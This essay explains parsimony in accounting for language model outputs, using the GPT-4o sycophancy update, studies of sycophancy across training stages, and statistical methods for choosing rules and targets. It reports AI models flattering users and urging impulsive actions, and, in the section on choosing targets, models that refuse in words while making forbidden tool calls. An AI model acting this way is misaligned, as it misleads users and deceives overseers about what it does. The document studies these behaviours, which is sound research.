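# Parsimony in explaining model behaviour: how to choose the simplest rule that predicts an aspect of the output

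## What it means to explain a model's output by a simple rule

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, continue a text by predicting one small piece at a time. Chatbots' replies differ between prompts, versions and companies, and researchers and developers try to explain why. Parsimony, or Ockham's razor, is the preference for explanations that assume less. For language models, it means choosing one aspect of the output, looking for the simplest rule that predicts it, and adding another cause only when the evidence requires one.

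Two of Isaac Newton's rules of reasoning are versions of parsimony. The first is to admit no more causes than are true and sufficient to explain the appearances, and the second is to assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible. In a public lecture carried by PBS Wisconsin, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober connects the second rule with unification. One theory of motion for the moon and the falling apple is simpler than a separate theory for each. Similarly, a chatbot's replies about medicine and about money may look like separate effects but share a cause. The rule can mislead, however, because similar-looking replies may have different causes.

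### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The program then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "all", "the" has probability 0.77, so the probability of continuing with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A setting called temperature controls how likely the program is to draw less probable tokens.

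Because a model's output is sampled at random, the same prompt can yield different replies on different runs, and a single reply is weak evidence about the model. An explanation usually has to predict how often the output has a certain property over many prompts and runs.

The probabilities depend on the model's input, which includes the prompt the user types. Developers usually put a system prompt before it, which sets the assistant's role and tone and which the user does not normally see. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long. Two assistants that use the same network may behave differently because their system prompts differ.

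The probabilities also depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, developers have the model predict the next token in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and correct the weights after each error. This produces a base model, which continues text but often fails to follow instructions. For example, when a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it responded with another instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

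Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on many thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. They then collect judgements, from people or other models, about which of two responses is better, and train the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Many models are also trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. These later stages give each response a score, called a reward, and shift the weights towards responses that score well, regardless of why they do.

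### An assistant that agrees more than its predecessor

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated them or agreed with them too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

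To explain the change, we first choose a target, which is the aspect of the output that the explanation is meant to predict. Here the target could be whether a reply endorses what the user has just claimed. A behavioural difference is a measured difference in output between two models, versions, prompts or settings. If both versions are given the same 1,000 mistaken claims, and the old one endorses 200 and the new one 350, the behavioural difference is 15 percentage points. A rule is a statement that predicts the target from the prompt, the setting or the model's training, for example "the new version endorses mistaken claims more often, whatever the topic". A mechanism is a cause of the behaviour, inside the model or in its training, whose removal would change the behaviour.

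Separate explanations for each topic in the transcripts predict nothing about topics nobody has tested. The new version praises a weak business plan, perhaps because its training data contained more promotional writing. It endorses a doubtful self-diagnosis, perhaps because developers trained it to be gentle with sick people. Both explanations are plausible, but another is easy to invent for the next topic. The single rule that the new version agrees with users more, whatever the topic, predicts that agreement will also rise on tax, chess and gardening. If it failed to rise on even one of them, that would count against the rule.

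Sober, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a similar choice in research on chimpanzees. In some experiments, experimenters take food away if they see a chimpanzee reaching for it, and the chimpanzees shift to behaviour that the experimenters cannot see. A sceptic can explain each experiment by a learned response to the experimenter's behaviour, but needs a different response each time. The hypothesis that chimpanzees form beliefs about what others see covers all the experiments. It is simpler in that one explanation replaces many, but it posits a more complex process than any of them.

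One experiment gives some idea of how widely the rule "the chatbot sides with the user" holds across topics. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants decision tasks from a set of thirty, including portfolio choice, sharing money and forecasting the stock market. Participants stated which way they leaned, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was more agreeable than disagreeable, and more flattering than critical, in all thirty tasks. It gave significantly more arguments for the user's leaning than against it in 23 tasks, and significantly more against it in one. The rule therefore predicts the direction of the chatbot's tone in all thirty tasks, but the balance of its arguments only in most of them.

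The researchers also prompted the chatbot to be more sycophantic. Agreeableness and flattery rose in every task, and the share of supporting arguments rose in 27 of them. One would expect a single change to have such a wide effect if the topics share a mechanism, though the ordinary level of sycophancy could still have another source. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rising trend over time. This counts against the broader rule that newer models agree more, which would have been a natural guess after the GPT-4o episode.

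### From a rule to a cause

A rule can fit the output closely and still explain little. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) compared a model's predictions with those of rules that count which tokens follow which in the training data. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed those exact words, another drops "tired", and another accepts any word in its place. The best-matching rule's most probable next token matched the model's 79% of the time on a collection of children's stories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia, which is high for such crude rules. But Nguyen selected the rule for each prediction after seeing the prediction, and had 378 distinct rules to choose from when using up to seven tokens of context. Nguyen therefore calls the result a description, and reserves "explanation" for an account that predicts in advance when a rule will apply,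 and why. An account of a model's replies in terms of their topic is also a description in this sense if someone picks it after reading the replies.

A rule can predict a model's output in advance without identifying the mechanism behind it. The rule that the new GPT-4o agrees more on every topic could be perfectly accurate without explaining why it agrees more. OpenAI named several possible causes in the update, which combined changes to the use of user feedback, to memory (information kept from a user's earlier conversations) and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The feedback change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

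We can't tell from OpenAI's two remedies which of these candidates is right. Late on the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On the Monday it began restoring the previous version, which undid all the changes at once. Identifying the mechanism would require training versions that each lack one of the changes and comparing them, and OpenAI's account describes no such comparison.

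Behaviours that share a name can also have different causes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saved stages of training from five families of open models on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even the base models shifted towards B, and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger with a record of mistakes. Post-training changed the size of these effects but largely kept their direction. In another test, the models answered first and were then told, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model that could be compared with its base gave up correct answers more often than the base did. People call both behaviours sycophancy, but removing post-training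 would remove most of the second and leave the first. The evidence comes mainly from small models answering with a single letter, so it may not apply to long replies.

The same experiments show how one rate can mix two causes. Yao and colleagues define the gap as the log probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested one. The push is how much a suggestion reduces the gap. The suggested answer can replace the model's own answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

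Suppose a model gives its own answer probability 0.8 and the suggested answer 0.1. Its answer then has a lead of log 8, or about 2.1. A push of 1.6 toward the suggested answer reduces the lead to about 0.5, so the model keeps its answer. If another model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, its lead is only about 0.5, and the same push changes its answer. The second model changes its answer more often even though the suggestion moves both models equally. Post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's answer by between two and twenty. Post-trained models therefore changed fewer answers when the prompt contained the claim, even though it influenced them just as much.

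### Two senses of parsimony

Choosing the simplest of several possible mechanisms requires a definition of simplicity. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, distinguish two kinds of parsimony. Parsimony by components favours the explanation with fewer causes, mechanisms or variables. Parsimony by constraints favours the explanation that is compatible with fewer possible outcomes. In their example of an untested drug, the hypothesis that it has no effect is compatible with only one result, whereas the hypothesis that it has some effect, good or bad and of any size, is compatible with almost any result.

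Parsimony by components and parsimony by constraints often go together. Each variable added to a regression is one more component, and it also widens the range of data that the regression can fit. The two differ when the components are neither adjustable nor uncertain. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged matter, is parsimonious only by constraints, because it posits many components yet makes extremely precise predictions.

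Someone who compares explanations of an assistant's behaviour only by counting causes may also prefer one that fits almost any result. For example, after an update, the assistant's agreement with users might rise, fall or stay level on each of ten topics, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible patterns. One explanation is that the update made the assistant "more eager to please in some ways". This names one cause and is compatible with all 58,025 patterns that include at least one rise. Another explanation is that a reward for approval raises agreement on every topic except three named medical ones, where a second reward exactly cancels the effect. This names two causes and is compatible with only one pattern.

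Counting the components of a rule is uncertain because it depends on what counts as one component. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found separate directions in models' internal activity for sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise, and could strengthen or weaken either behaviour without affecting the other. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but from the network's fourteenth layer onward the modes were perfectly separable in the internal activity. What looks like one component in the text may therefore be two or three inside the network. Vennemeyer and colleagues' result is stronger evidence about the number of mechanisms because they intervened on the behaviours, whereas a difference in internal activity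 alone may not affect the output.

An extra component can also be justified if it keeps the rest of the explanation simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* gives the example of Neptune. Astronomers explained irregularities in other planets' orbits by postulating a planet that nobody could yet observe directly, without changing the laws of motion. Similarly, one more mechanism in a model may replace a long list of exceptions.

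### Silence and denial about further causes

Suppose the reward from thumbs-up ratings predicted the whole rise in GPT-4o's agreement. Sober, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, distinguishes two razors that would lead to different conclusions about memory. John Stuart Mill saw no point in explaining an event by A and B when A suffices. This is a razor of silence, under which we would not claim that memory contributed, but would leave open whether it did. Under a razor of denial, we would prefer the explanation that the reward contributed and memory did not. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan took this stronger position in 1903, when he held that if a lower mental faculty suffices to explain an animal's behaviour, we should deny that the higher faculty is present.

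One can claim that the reward is enough to predict the rise in GPT-4o's sycophancy without saying whether memory also contributed. Claiming that memory played no part requires a separate test, such as running the same prompts with memory on and off. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases and that it had no evidence of a broad increase. This lack of evidence does not show that memory has no broad effect.

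It is safer to say nothing about B, because neither "A and B" nor "A and not B" can be more probable than A alone. This holds whether or not simplicity is ever evidence for a claim, which is a harder question. But saying nothing about B is a drawback for a developer who wants to remove the behaviour and not merely predict it. If memory alone can also produce the agreement, removing the reward will not remove the agreement.

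A cause that is not needed to predict a model's output may still exist, which is easy to forget when the cause is something like an aim. If a rule about prompts predicts when an assistant agrees, the explanation does not need to add that the model represents the user's approval and pursues it, but the network may still contain such a representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes believing a simpler theory from adopting it as a working theory. A researcher can adopt the rule about prompts as a working theory while looking inside the network for other causes.

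Even a well-supported rule may be of little use for a related question. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers how the chatbot's advice would affect participants' decisions, and 82.3% expected people with opposite leanings to end up further apart. They ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than participants who had no chat. A rule that correctly described the chatbot's tone did not predict this. Asking how few mechanisms are enough to explain a model's output therefore means little until someone has named what those mechanisms are supposed to predict.

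## Choosing which aspect of the output to predict

Suppose an insurance company's assistant answers each claim with a decision and a paragraph of reasons. The rule "it accepts claims under £500 and rejects the others" might predict the decisions very well, but it would be almost useless for predicting how long the replies are, how apologetic they sound or which words they contain. Whether the assistant's behaviour has a simple explanation therefore depends on which aspect of the output we want to predict, so we have to choose that aspect before we compare rules.

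Scientists face the same choice whenever they simplify a complicated system. *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flock of birds. Predicting where every bird will be takes six numbers per bird, three for position and three for velocity, so a flock of 1,000 birds takes 6,000. Predicting only where the centre of the flock is heading may take just fifteen, which give the centre's position and the flock's overall momentum and rough shape. Those fifteen numbers would not help to predict the path of one particular bird.

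In this method, the scientist decides what to predict, how serious each error is and how much each future moment matters before searching for a smaller description. Wolpert and colleagues object that earlier work judged such descriptions without considering what they were for. By some earlier criteria, a description is valid if its present state is enough to predict its own next state. A description that assigns the number 7 to every possible flock passes this test, because 7 always follows 7. A similar rule for a language model would be that every reply contains words, which is simple and accurate but useless.

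### Targets and who needs them

People who work with language models want to predict many different things about generated text. These are common targets:

| Target | Possible value | Who needs to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | "the", after "thanks for all" | Researchers who compare a model with its training data; engineers who speed up generation by having a smaller model guess several tokens ahead |
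| Frequency of a word | 3 uses per 10,000 words | Editors, and developers who want to remove a verbal habit |
| Length | 240 tokens | Companies that pay for each token |
| Tone | Flattering, neutral or critical | Developers who check an update for sycophancy |
| Factual verdict | Yes or no | People who use a model to check claims or sort documents |
| Refusal | Refuses or complies | Developers who test whether a model turns down harmful requests but not harmless ones |
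| Action | Pays a claim, sends an email or does nothing | Companies that run agents, which are models that can operate other software |

A program can count tokens, but deciding whether a reply is flattering or is a refusal takes judgement. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to classify replies as refusals or not, and a second model agreed with it on 97.4% of 538 examples. For actions, the paper used twenty fixed checks, such as whether a request to a software tool left out a required approval. The checks also flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of runs on harmless requests, depending on the model. Errors like these limit how accurate any rule can appear. If 3% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect rule for refusal will seem to fail on about 3% of replies.

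### Predicting part of a text

A target T is a function of the full text Y of a reply, T = f(Y), where f might count the tokens in Y or extract the decision. Many different texts share one value of T. If T is the decision, a single sentence accepting a claim has the same value as three pages of legal argument with the same conclusion. A rule for T can therefore leave out anything in the prompt that changes Y without changing T. For example, when a claimant writes in French, every word of the reply may change, but a rule for the decision need not mention language if the decision stays the same.

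Information theory lets us calculate how much of the text such a rule leaves out. Its unit of uncertainty is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one toss of a fair coin. Suppose the assistant accepts half of all claims, so that its decision carries 1 bit of uncertainty, and a rule predicts the decision correctly 90% of the time, whether it predicts yes or no. The uncertainty that remains is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits,

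so the rule gains 0.531 bits.

Suppose the full reply has 100 tokens with 2 bits of uncertainty each, or 200 bits in total. If the rule predicts nothing about the reply except the decision, its gain is still 0.531 bits, which is 53% of the uncertainty about the decision but only 0.27% of the uncertainty about the text. Even a rule that always predicted the decision correctly would remove only 0.5% of the uncertainty about the text.

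The part of a target's variation that a rule leaves unpredicted is the residual. Here it is 47% if the target is the decision and 99.7% if the target is the text. An accountant who needs only the decisions can ignore the second figure. A researcher who claims that the rule explains the assistant's replies cannot. (Neither figure counts the bits needed to state the rule itself, which are part of its description length.)

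Accuracy alone can also mislead. If the assistant accepts 90% of all claims, the rule "it always accepts" is 90% accurate but gains none of the 0.469 bits that the decision carries. Wolpert and colleagues note that when a target hardly varies, a prediction can be accurate without using any information about the system, and that the usual measures of accuracy don't correct for this. The better measure depends on the purpose. The accountant may be satisfied with 90% accuracy however easy it was to achieve, but someone who wants to know what the decision depends on learns nothing from the rule.

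### The smallest summary that is enough

To predict a target, a rule needs some information about the prompt, but usually not all of it. Two prompts are equivalent for a target T if they give every value of T the same probability:

P(T | x) = P(T | x′).

If we group all equivalent prompts together, a prompt's group is the smallest summary of it that predicts T as well as the whole prompt does. A coarser summary would merge prompts that require different predictions, and a finer one would keep distinctions that make no difference to T. Statisticians call this smallest summary a minimal sufficient statistic.

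For example, the assistant might accept 95% of claims under £500, 50% of larger claims with a receipt and 5% of larger claims without one. If nothing else affects the decision, three groups are enough to predict it, however many claims arrive. Predicting the full text would require a separate group for almost every claim, because replies mention names, dates and damaged items. Predicting the decision instead of the text can never require more groups, because prompts that give the same probabilities for every text also give the same probabilities for anything we calculate from the text, such as the decision.

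Physicists use the same construction to predict sequences of measurements. In Still and Crutchfield (2007), *Structure or Noise?*, two past sequences belong to the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The target is the entire future, but Crutchfield, James and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems*, point out that the method extends directly to a target that treats some futures as the same.

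In a critical reply to Wolpert and colleagues, Crutchfield and colleagues said they thought the framework might be little more than new notation for existing methods. They argued that the causal states are already enough to calculate any statistic of the process, so there is no need to find a separate summary for each target. This is correct, but it helps little with a language model. A summary that served every target would have to distinguish almost all prompts, so it would be hardly smaller than the prompts themselves. The network already gives the probabilities of every possible reply, but we want something much smaller, and we can only get it by giving up most targets.

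### Trading accuracy for a coarser summary

Even for one target, the exact summary may be too large to use. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction*, note that for many processes, perhaps most, storing the causal states would take infinite memory. The summary then has to leave out some predictive information. Their example is slime mould cells, which track only the concentration gradient of one chemical when they gather into a fruiting body.

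Still and Crutchfield set out the trade as a quantity to minimise. If X is the prompt, R a summary of it and T the target, their formula becomes

I(X; R) + β I(X; T | R).

The first term is the number of bits the summary keeps about the prompt. The second is the number of bits about the target that are in the prompt but not in the summary. β sets how much weight the second term has relative to the first. A very high β gives the exact summary, and a very low one puts all prompts into a single group.

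Still and Crutchfield applied the original formula to a source of binary symbols, using the last five symbols to predict the next two. The exact summary had six states. The best four-state summary lost only 0.5% of the predictive information, the best three-state summary lost 2%, the best two-state summary lost 9%, and a single state lost all of it. They considered three states a good compromise. Going from four states to three saves 0.49 bits of memory and loses another 1.5 percentage points of the predictive information, whereas going from three to two saves 0.62 bits and loses another 7 points.

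In the insurance example, suppose half of the claims are under £500, a quarter are larger with a receipt and a quarter are larger without one. If we merge the two groups of larger claims, we get back the rule "it accepts claims under £500 and rejects the others". The best guesses are right 84% of the time with either three groups or two. But merging loses about a fifth of the information about the decision, because it no longer separates the larger claims that are almost certain to be rejected from those with an even chance. This loss would matter to a claims manager deciding which cases a person should check, though not to someone who only counts correct guesses.

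### Rules built from short word sequences

Nguyen's 2024 study of N-grams, which are sequences of N tokens, took the next token as its target. It shows how much of a good fit can come from how the rules are selected. The rules count what follows short sequences in the training data, and for each prediction Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. One measure of distance was half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

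The main test used about 22,000 tokens from 100 children's stories that a small model had not seen in training. When the rules could use one token of context, the selected rule had the same top choice as the model 30% of the time. This rose to 55% with three tokens and 79% with seven.

Nguyen also tested one rule fixed in advance. It finds the longest run of up to seven recent tokens that occurs in the training data and counts what came next. This rule agreed with the model 57% of the time on the stories and 44% on Wikipedia, compared with 79% and 68% for the rules selected afterwards. Choosing afterwards among runs of different lengths raised agreement by about nine percentage points on both datasets. The rest of the improvement came from adding rules that drop tokens or accept any token in their place, which also gave more rules to choose from.

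Taken to an extreme, this kind of selection can make any model look simple. Nguyen points out that if the set had one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting its own token with certainty, some rule would always match the model's top choice. Agreement would be 100%, but we would learn nothing from it. The distance between a rule's probabilities and the model's therefore matters too. A rule that is certain of one token is at least 0.5 away from a model that divides its probability evenly between two. In the children's stories, the average distance fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so the longer rules did approximate the model's probabilities better.

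The study found that the rules fit best where five separately trained copies of a model gave nearly the same probabilities. This is the closest it came to an explanation in Nguyen's sense, and it helps predict when some rule will fit, but not which rule.

A good fit to the next token is also weak evidence of a good fit to longer stretches of text. If a rule matches 79% of a model's top choices and the matches are independent, it matches twenty in a row less than 1% of the time.

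### Later predictions from simple features

One rule can cover all predictions. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, predicted the log probability that a model gives to a word in a sentence. They used a weighted sum of three features: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how similar its meaning is to that of its context. They fitted the weights separately for each of more than 1,400 checkpoints saved during training, but used the same weights for every word within a checkpoint.

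The fit peaked early in training, when the three features explained between 86% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model. It then declined, but except in the very first steps it never fell below half. The fit was almost the same on sentences that the researchers had not used to set the weights. Michaelov and colleagues contrast this with Nguyen's approach. Their result is better evidence of a general regularity, because nobody chose the formula word by word. However, the two studies' percentages are not comparable, since one study predicted the model's top choice and the other predicted the probability of a given word.

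Other work predicts whether a model will answer correctly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments from 2024 on GPT-4, now an old model. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Researchers had expected this kind of difference from models trained to predict text. The rule that common answers are easier for the model therefore predicts in advance where the model will fail, which Nguyen's rules could not do, but it does not predict which wrong number the model will give.

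A target can also describe many replies at once. In *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) wanted to help people choose a prompt without running a model on every candidate. They had five open models sort 625 software requirements into two classes, using 9,000 prompts that differed only in how they worded the definitions of the classes. Using 124 measurable features of the wording, they could predict 38% to 42% of the variation in how well a prompt performed. Word length, sentence length and the density of conjunctions helped across models, while variety of vocabulary was irrelevant. These predictions might be good enough to discard weak prompts without running them, but they don't show which requirements a model will misclassify, because the target was the score for the whole set.

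*PHRBench* (2026) used 24 features of the prompt to predict how a model reasons after a hallucination, a false statement it has produced. Prompt length accounted for 21% of the features' total contribution to the predictions, more than any other feature, and the top seven together accounted for 68%. These percentages show how much the predictor relied on each feature, not how much of the variation in the models' reasoning it could predict. *PHRBench* warns against reading them as causal effects. Long prompts may tend to contain harder problems, in which case shortening a prompt would not improve the reasoning.

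### Ways of choosing badly

If we choose a target after seeing the results, a simple rule may fit it only by chance. Suppose we compare two versions of an assistant that do not differ, and test them on twenty targets such as length, tone and the use of lists. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one apparent difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If we then report only a target that showed a difference, we will seem to have found a simple behavioural difference. We can guard against this by naming the target before looking at the replies, or by checking the chosen target on new prompts.

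Another mistake is to apply a rule found for one target to a related one. For example, a developer with a good rule for when a model refuses harmful requests in chat may assume that it also predicts what the model does as an agent. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that a model can refuse in words and take the forbidden action in the same interaction. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its text 266 times, and 211 of those refusals (79%) came with a forbidden tool call.

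Gupta and colleagues compared chat with tool use more systematically. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three: one for ordinary chat, one for a model with tools, and one with tools and added pressure to comply. Five open models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. Of the requests that a model had refused, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe action when the model had tools and the prompt added no pressure. Some of this gap may come from wording, since the tool prompts named specific tools and the chat prompts did not. Cartagena and Teixeira's result does not have this problem, because the refusal and the action were responses to the same prompt.

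The relation between the two targets also varies with the setting and the model. With a safety reminder in the system prompt instead of a neutral prompt, the share of refused requests that led to unsafe actions fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested whether training several models to refuse 80 harmful requests in text would also stop them from using a search tool for such requests. For three combinations of model and training method, the effect carried over to tool use without harming how the models handled harmless requests. Some of the other models stopped using the tool for harmless requests too.

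A rule that predicts refusals may not predict unsafe actions, even if the same mechanism affects both. Gupta and colleagues measured a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. Across the five models, this signal was weaker in a randomly chosen unsafe run than in a randomly chosen safe one 76% to 86% of the time. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe actions, depending on the model, mostly because the model then used no tool at all. The signal therefore affects both refusals and actions, but a rule for refusals still predicts the actions poorly. Deciding whether one rule can cover several targets requires evidence from each of them.

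A target can also seem important because it is convenient to measure. Refusals in chat are easier to test than actions, since testing actions requires tools, simulated accounts and a definition of every forbidden step. A low rate of unsafe actions can also be misleading if the model rarely acts. Under ordinary prompts, Command R 7B acted unsafely on 11% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the five models, but it used a tool on only 11% of them, and every use was unsafe. It looks safest if the target is whether a model acts unsafely, but has the worst possible score if the target is whether its actions are safe when it does act.

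In the study by Michaelov and colleagues, the fit of their three features fell furthest in the largest models, late in training. By then these models already outperformed smaller ones on standard tests of ability. The researchers suggest that the large models' predictions had come to depend on more complex cues. If so, a rule that predicts an easy target, such as most of the variation in word probabilities, may miss much of what makes a large model more useful than a small one.

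### Rare outputs

Critics of simple targets can argue that the outputs that matter most are often rare. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous instructions in one reply out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 replies has about a 1% chance of including such a reply, but an assistant that writes a million replies a day will produce about ten of them daily. The rule "it never gives dangerous instructions" is still 99.999% accurate. Measuring uncertainty in bits also gives this target little weight, because it has only about 0.00018 bits of uncertainty per reply. Any average measure will therefore favour predicting the length of replies over predicting whether they are dangerous.

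This is a strong objection to choosing targets for their simplicity, but it doesn't rule out choosing a target on other grounds. One can predict whether the rare behaviour occurs, and give more weight to the most harmful errors. Wolpert and colleagues let the user decide how much each error counts, and mention that one might minimise the worst error instead of the average.

The behaviour we want to predict may never occur in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by estimating the probability p that each prompt produces the behaviour, instead of recording whether it did so once. This probability can be very small and still differ from prompt to prompt. The paper converts each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts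 above a given score falls roughly along a straight line as the score rises. Extending this line gives an estimate of how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger set.

In one comparison, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the risk among 90,000 such prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across tests of different sizes, forecasts of the worst prompt's risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecast still gives an estimate of the risk, which a test that only reports no failures does not.

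The method assumes that the test prompts resemble those of real users. In most of the experiments, the researchers also replaced the behaviour they cared about, useful instructions for making a dangerous substance, with something easier to measure, such as the probability of one particular sentence or keyword. Developers can apply the method to any failure that someone has thought of and can recognise in a reply, but they have to specify the failure before they can forecast it. To find harmful behaviours that nobody has described, people still have to read unusual outputs without a rule in mind.

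## Weighing a rule's fit against its complexity

A rule with enough exceptions can fit any set of replies, including chance features that the next set will lack. Statisticians therefore penalise complexity, and accept a more complicated rule only if its fit improves by more than the penalty increases. There are several ways to set the penalty, and they can lead to different choices of rule. But if two models do not differ, even the simplest explanation of their difference is wrong, so we should first check that they do.

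### Checking that there is a difference

The more tests we run, the more likely we are to find a false difference between two identical versions of an assistant. For twenty targets, the chance was 64%. Suppose we test 40 independent features of the replies at the 5% level, such as length, the number of lists and the use of the word "certainly". We should expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 false differences, and the chance of at least one is about 87%. We could easily think of a cause for each false difference we found.

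A common remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 40 features, each has to pass at the 0.125% level. This lowers the chance of finding any false difference to about 5%, but we will also miss more of the small differences that are real.

Real features of text are rarely independent. Long replies, for example, also tend to contain more lists and headings. The expected number of false differences is still two, but they tend to occur together, so a chance excess of long replies can look like a consistent change of style across several features.

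It is safer to also compare the old version with itself, by drawing two sets of replies to the same prompts and running all 40 tests. If far more than two features differ, the tests are faulty. For example, they may treat twenty replies to one prompt as independent evidence.

Very large samples can make even small differences statistically significant. With 100,000 replies from each version, a feature that appears in about half of them will pass the 5% test even if its observed rates differ by only half a percentage point. Two versions that really differ will almost always show a gap that large on some feature, so we also have to decide how large a difference is worth explaining.

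### Why a flexible explanation loses probability

Suppose a rule predicts which of two answers a model will choose, and its prediction matches the model's choice in 52 of 100 trials. One hypothesis is that the rule is no better than a coin toss, so the true rate of agreement is 0.5. Another is that the rate could be anything from 0 to 1, with all rates equally likely. The second hypothesis may seem safer because it includes 0.52, the rate that fits the data best.

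Bayesian statistics compares hypotheses by how probable each one made the data. If the rate is one half, the probability of exactly 52 agreements is

C(100, 52) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0735,

where C(100, 52) is the number of ways to choose 52 trials out of 100. If all rates are equally likely, every count from 0 to 100 is equally probable, so 52 has probability 1/101, or about 0.0099. The data therefore favour the fixed rate by about 7.4 to 1.

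The flexible hypothesis does worse because it also gave probability to outcomes such as 3 agreements and 97. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a general pattern in which a model that could fit many datasets need not give much probability to the one that occurred. *It's all in your head* (2026) recounts how, in 1988, the physicist Stephen Gull split the calculation into a term for fit and an "Occam term". Here the best rate, 0.52, makes the data 1.08 times as probable as a rate of one half does, but averaging over all possible rates divides that ratio by about eight.

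We did not have to assume that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, and the data can favour the flexible hypothesis. With 60 agreements, the data support the two almost equally, and with 65 they favour the flexible one by about 11 to 1.

The size of the penalty depends on how widely the flexible hypothesis spreads its probability. If it had allowed only rates between 0.4 and 0.6, the fixed rate would lead by about 1.6 to 1. The figure of 7.4 therefore comes partly from our decision to include rates like 0.03. Anyone proposing an explanation should state in advance how large an effect it predicts, because a vague prediction weakens the explanation even when the effect appears.

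Some Bayesians have also favoured simple hypotheses before seeing any data. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921 that simpler equations have higher prior probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karl Popper objected that "the law is a line" cannot be more probable than "the law is a parabola", because every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero. One reply is to count a curve as a parabola only if its squared term is not zero. This dispute does not affect the comparison of 52 agreements, which concerns only how probable each hypothesis made the data.

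### Predicting new replies

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike started from a different aim, which was to estimate how well a fitted model will predict new data from the same source. The Akaike information criterion prefers the model with the highest value of

log L − k,

where L is the probability of the data under the model's best-fitting version, the logarithm is natural, and k is the number of parameters that we adjusted to fit the data.

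To see why the formula subtracts k, suppose the true rate of agreement is one half. A sample of 100 trials will rarely contain exactly 50 agreements. If we fit the rate to the sample, the sample's log probability is on average about half a unit higher than under the true rate. If we then use the fitted rate to predict a new sample, the new sample's log probability is on average about half a unit lower than under the true rate. The fit to the old data therefore overstates the fit to new data by about one unit for each adjusted parameter.

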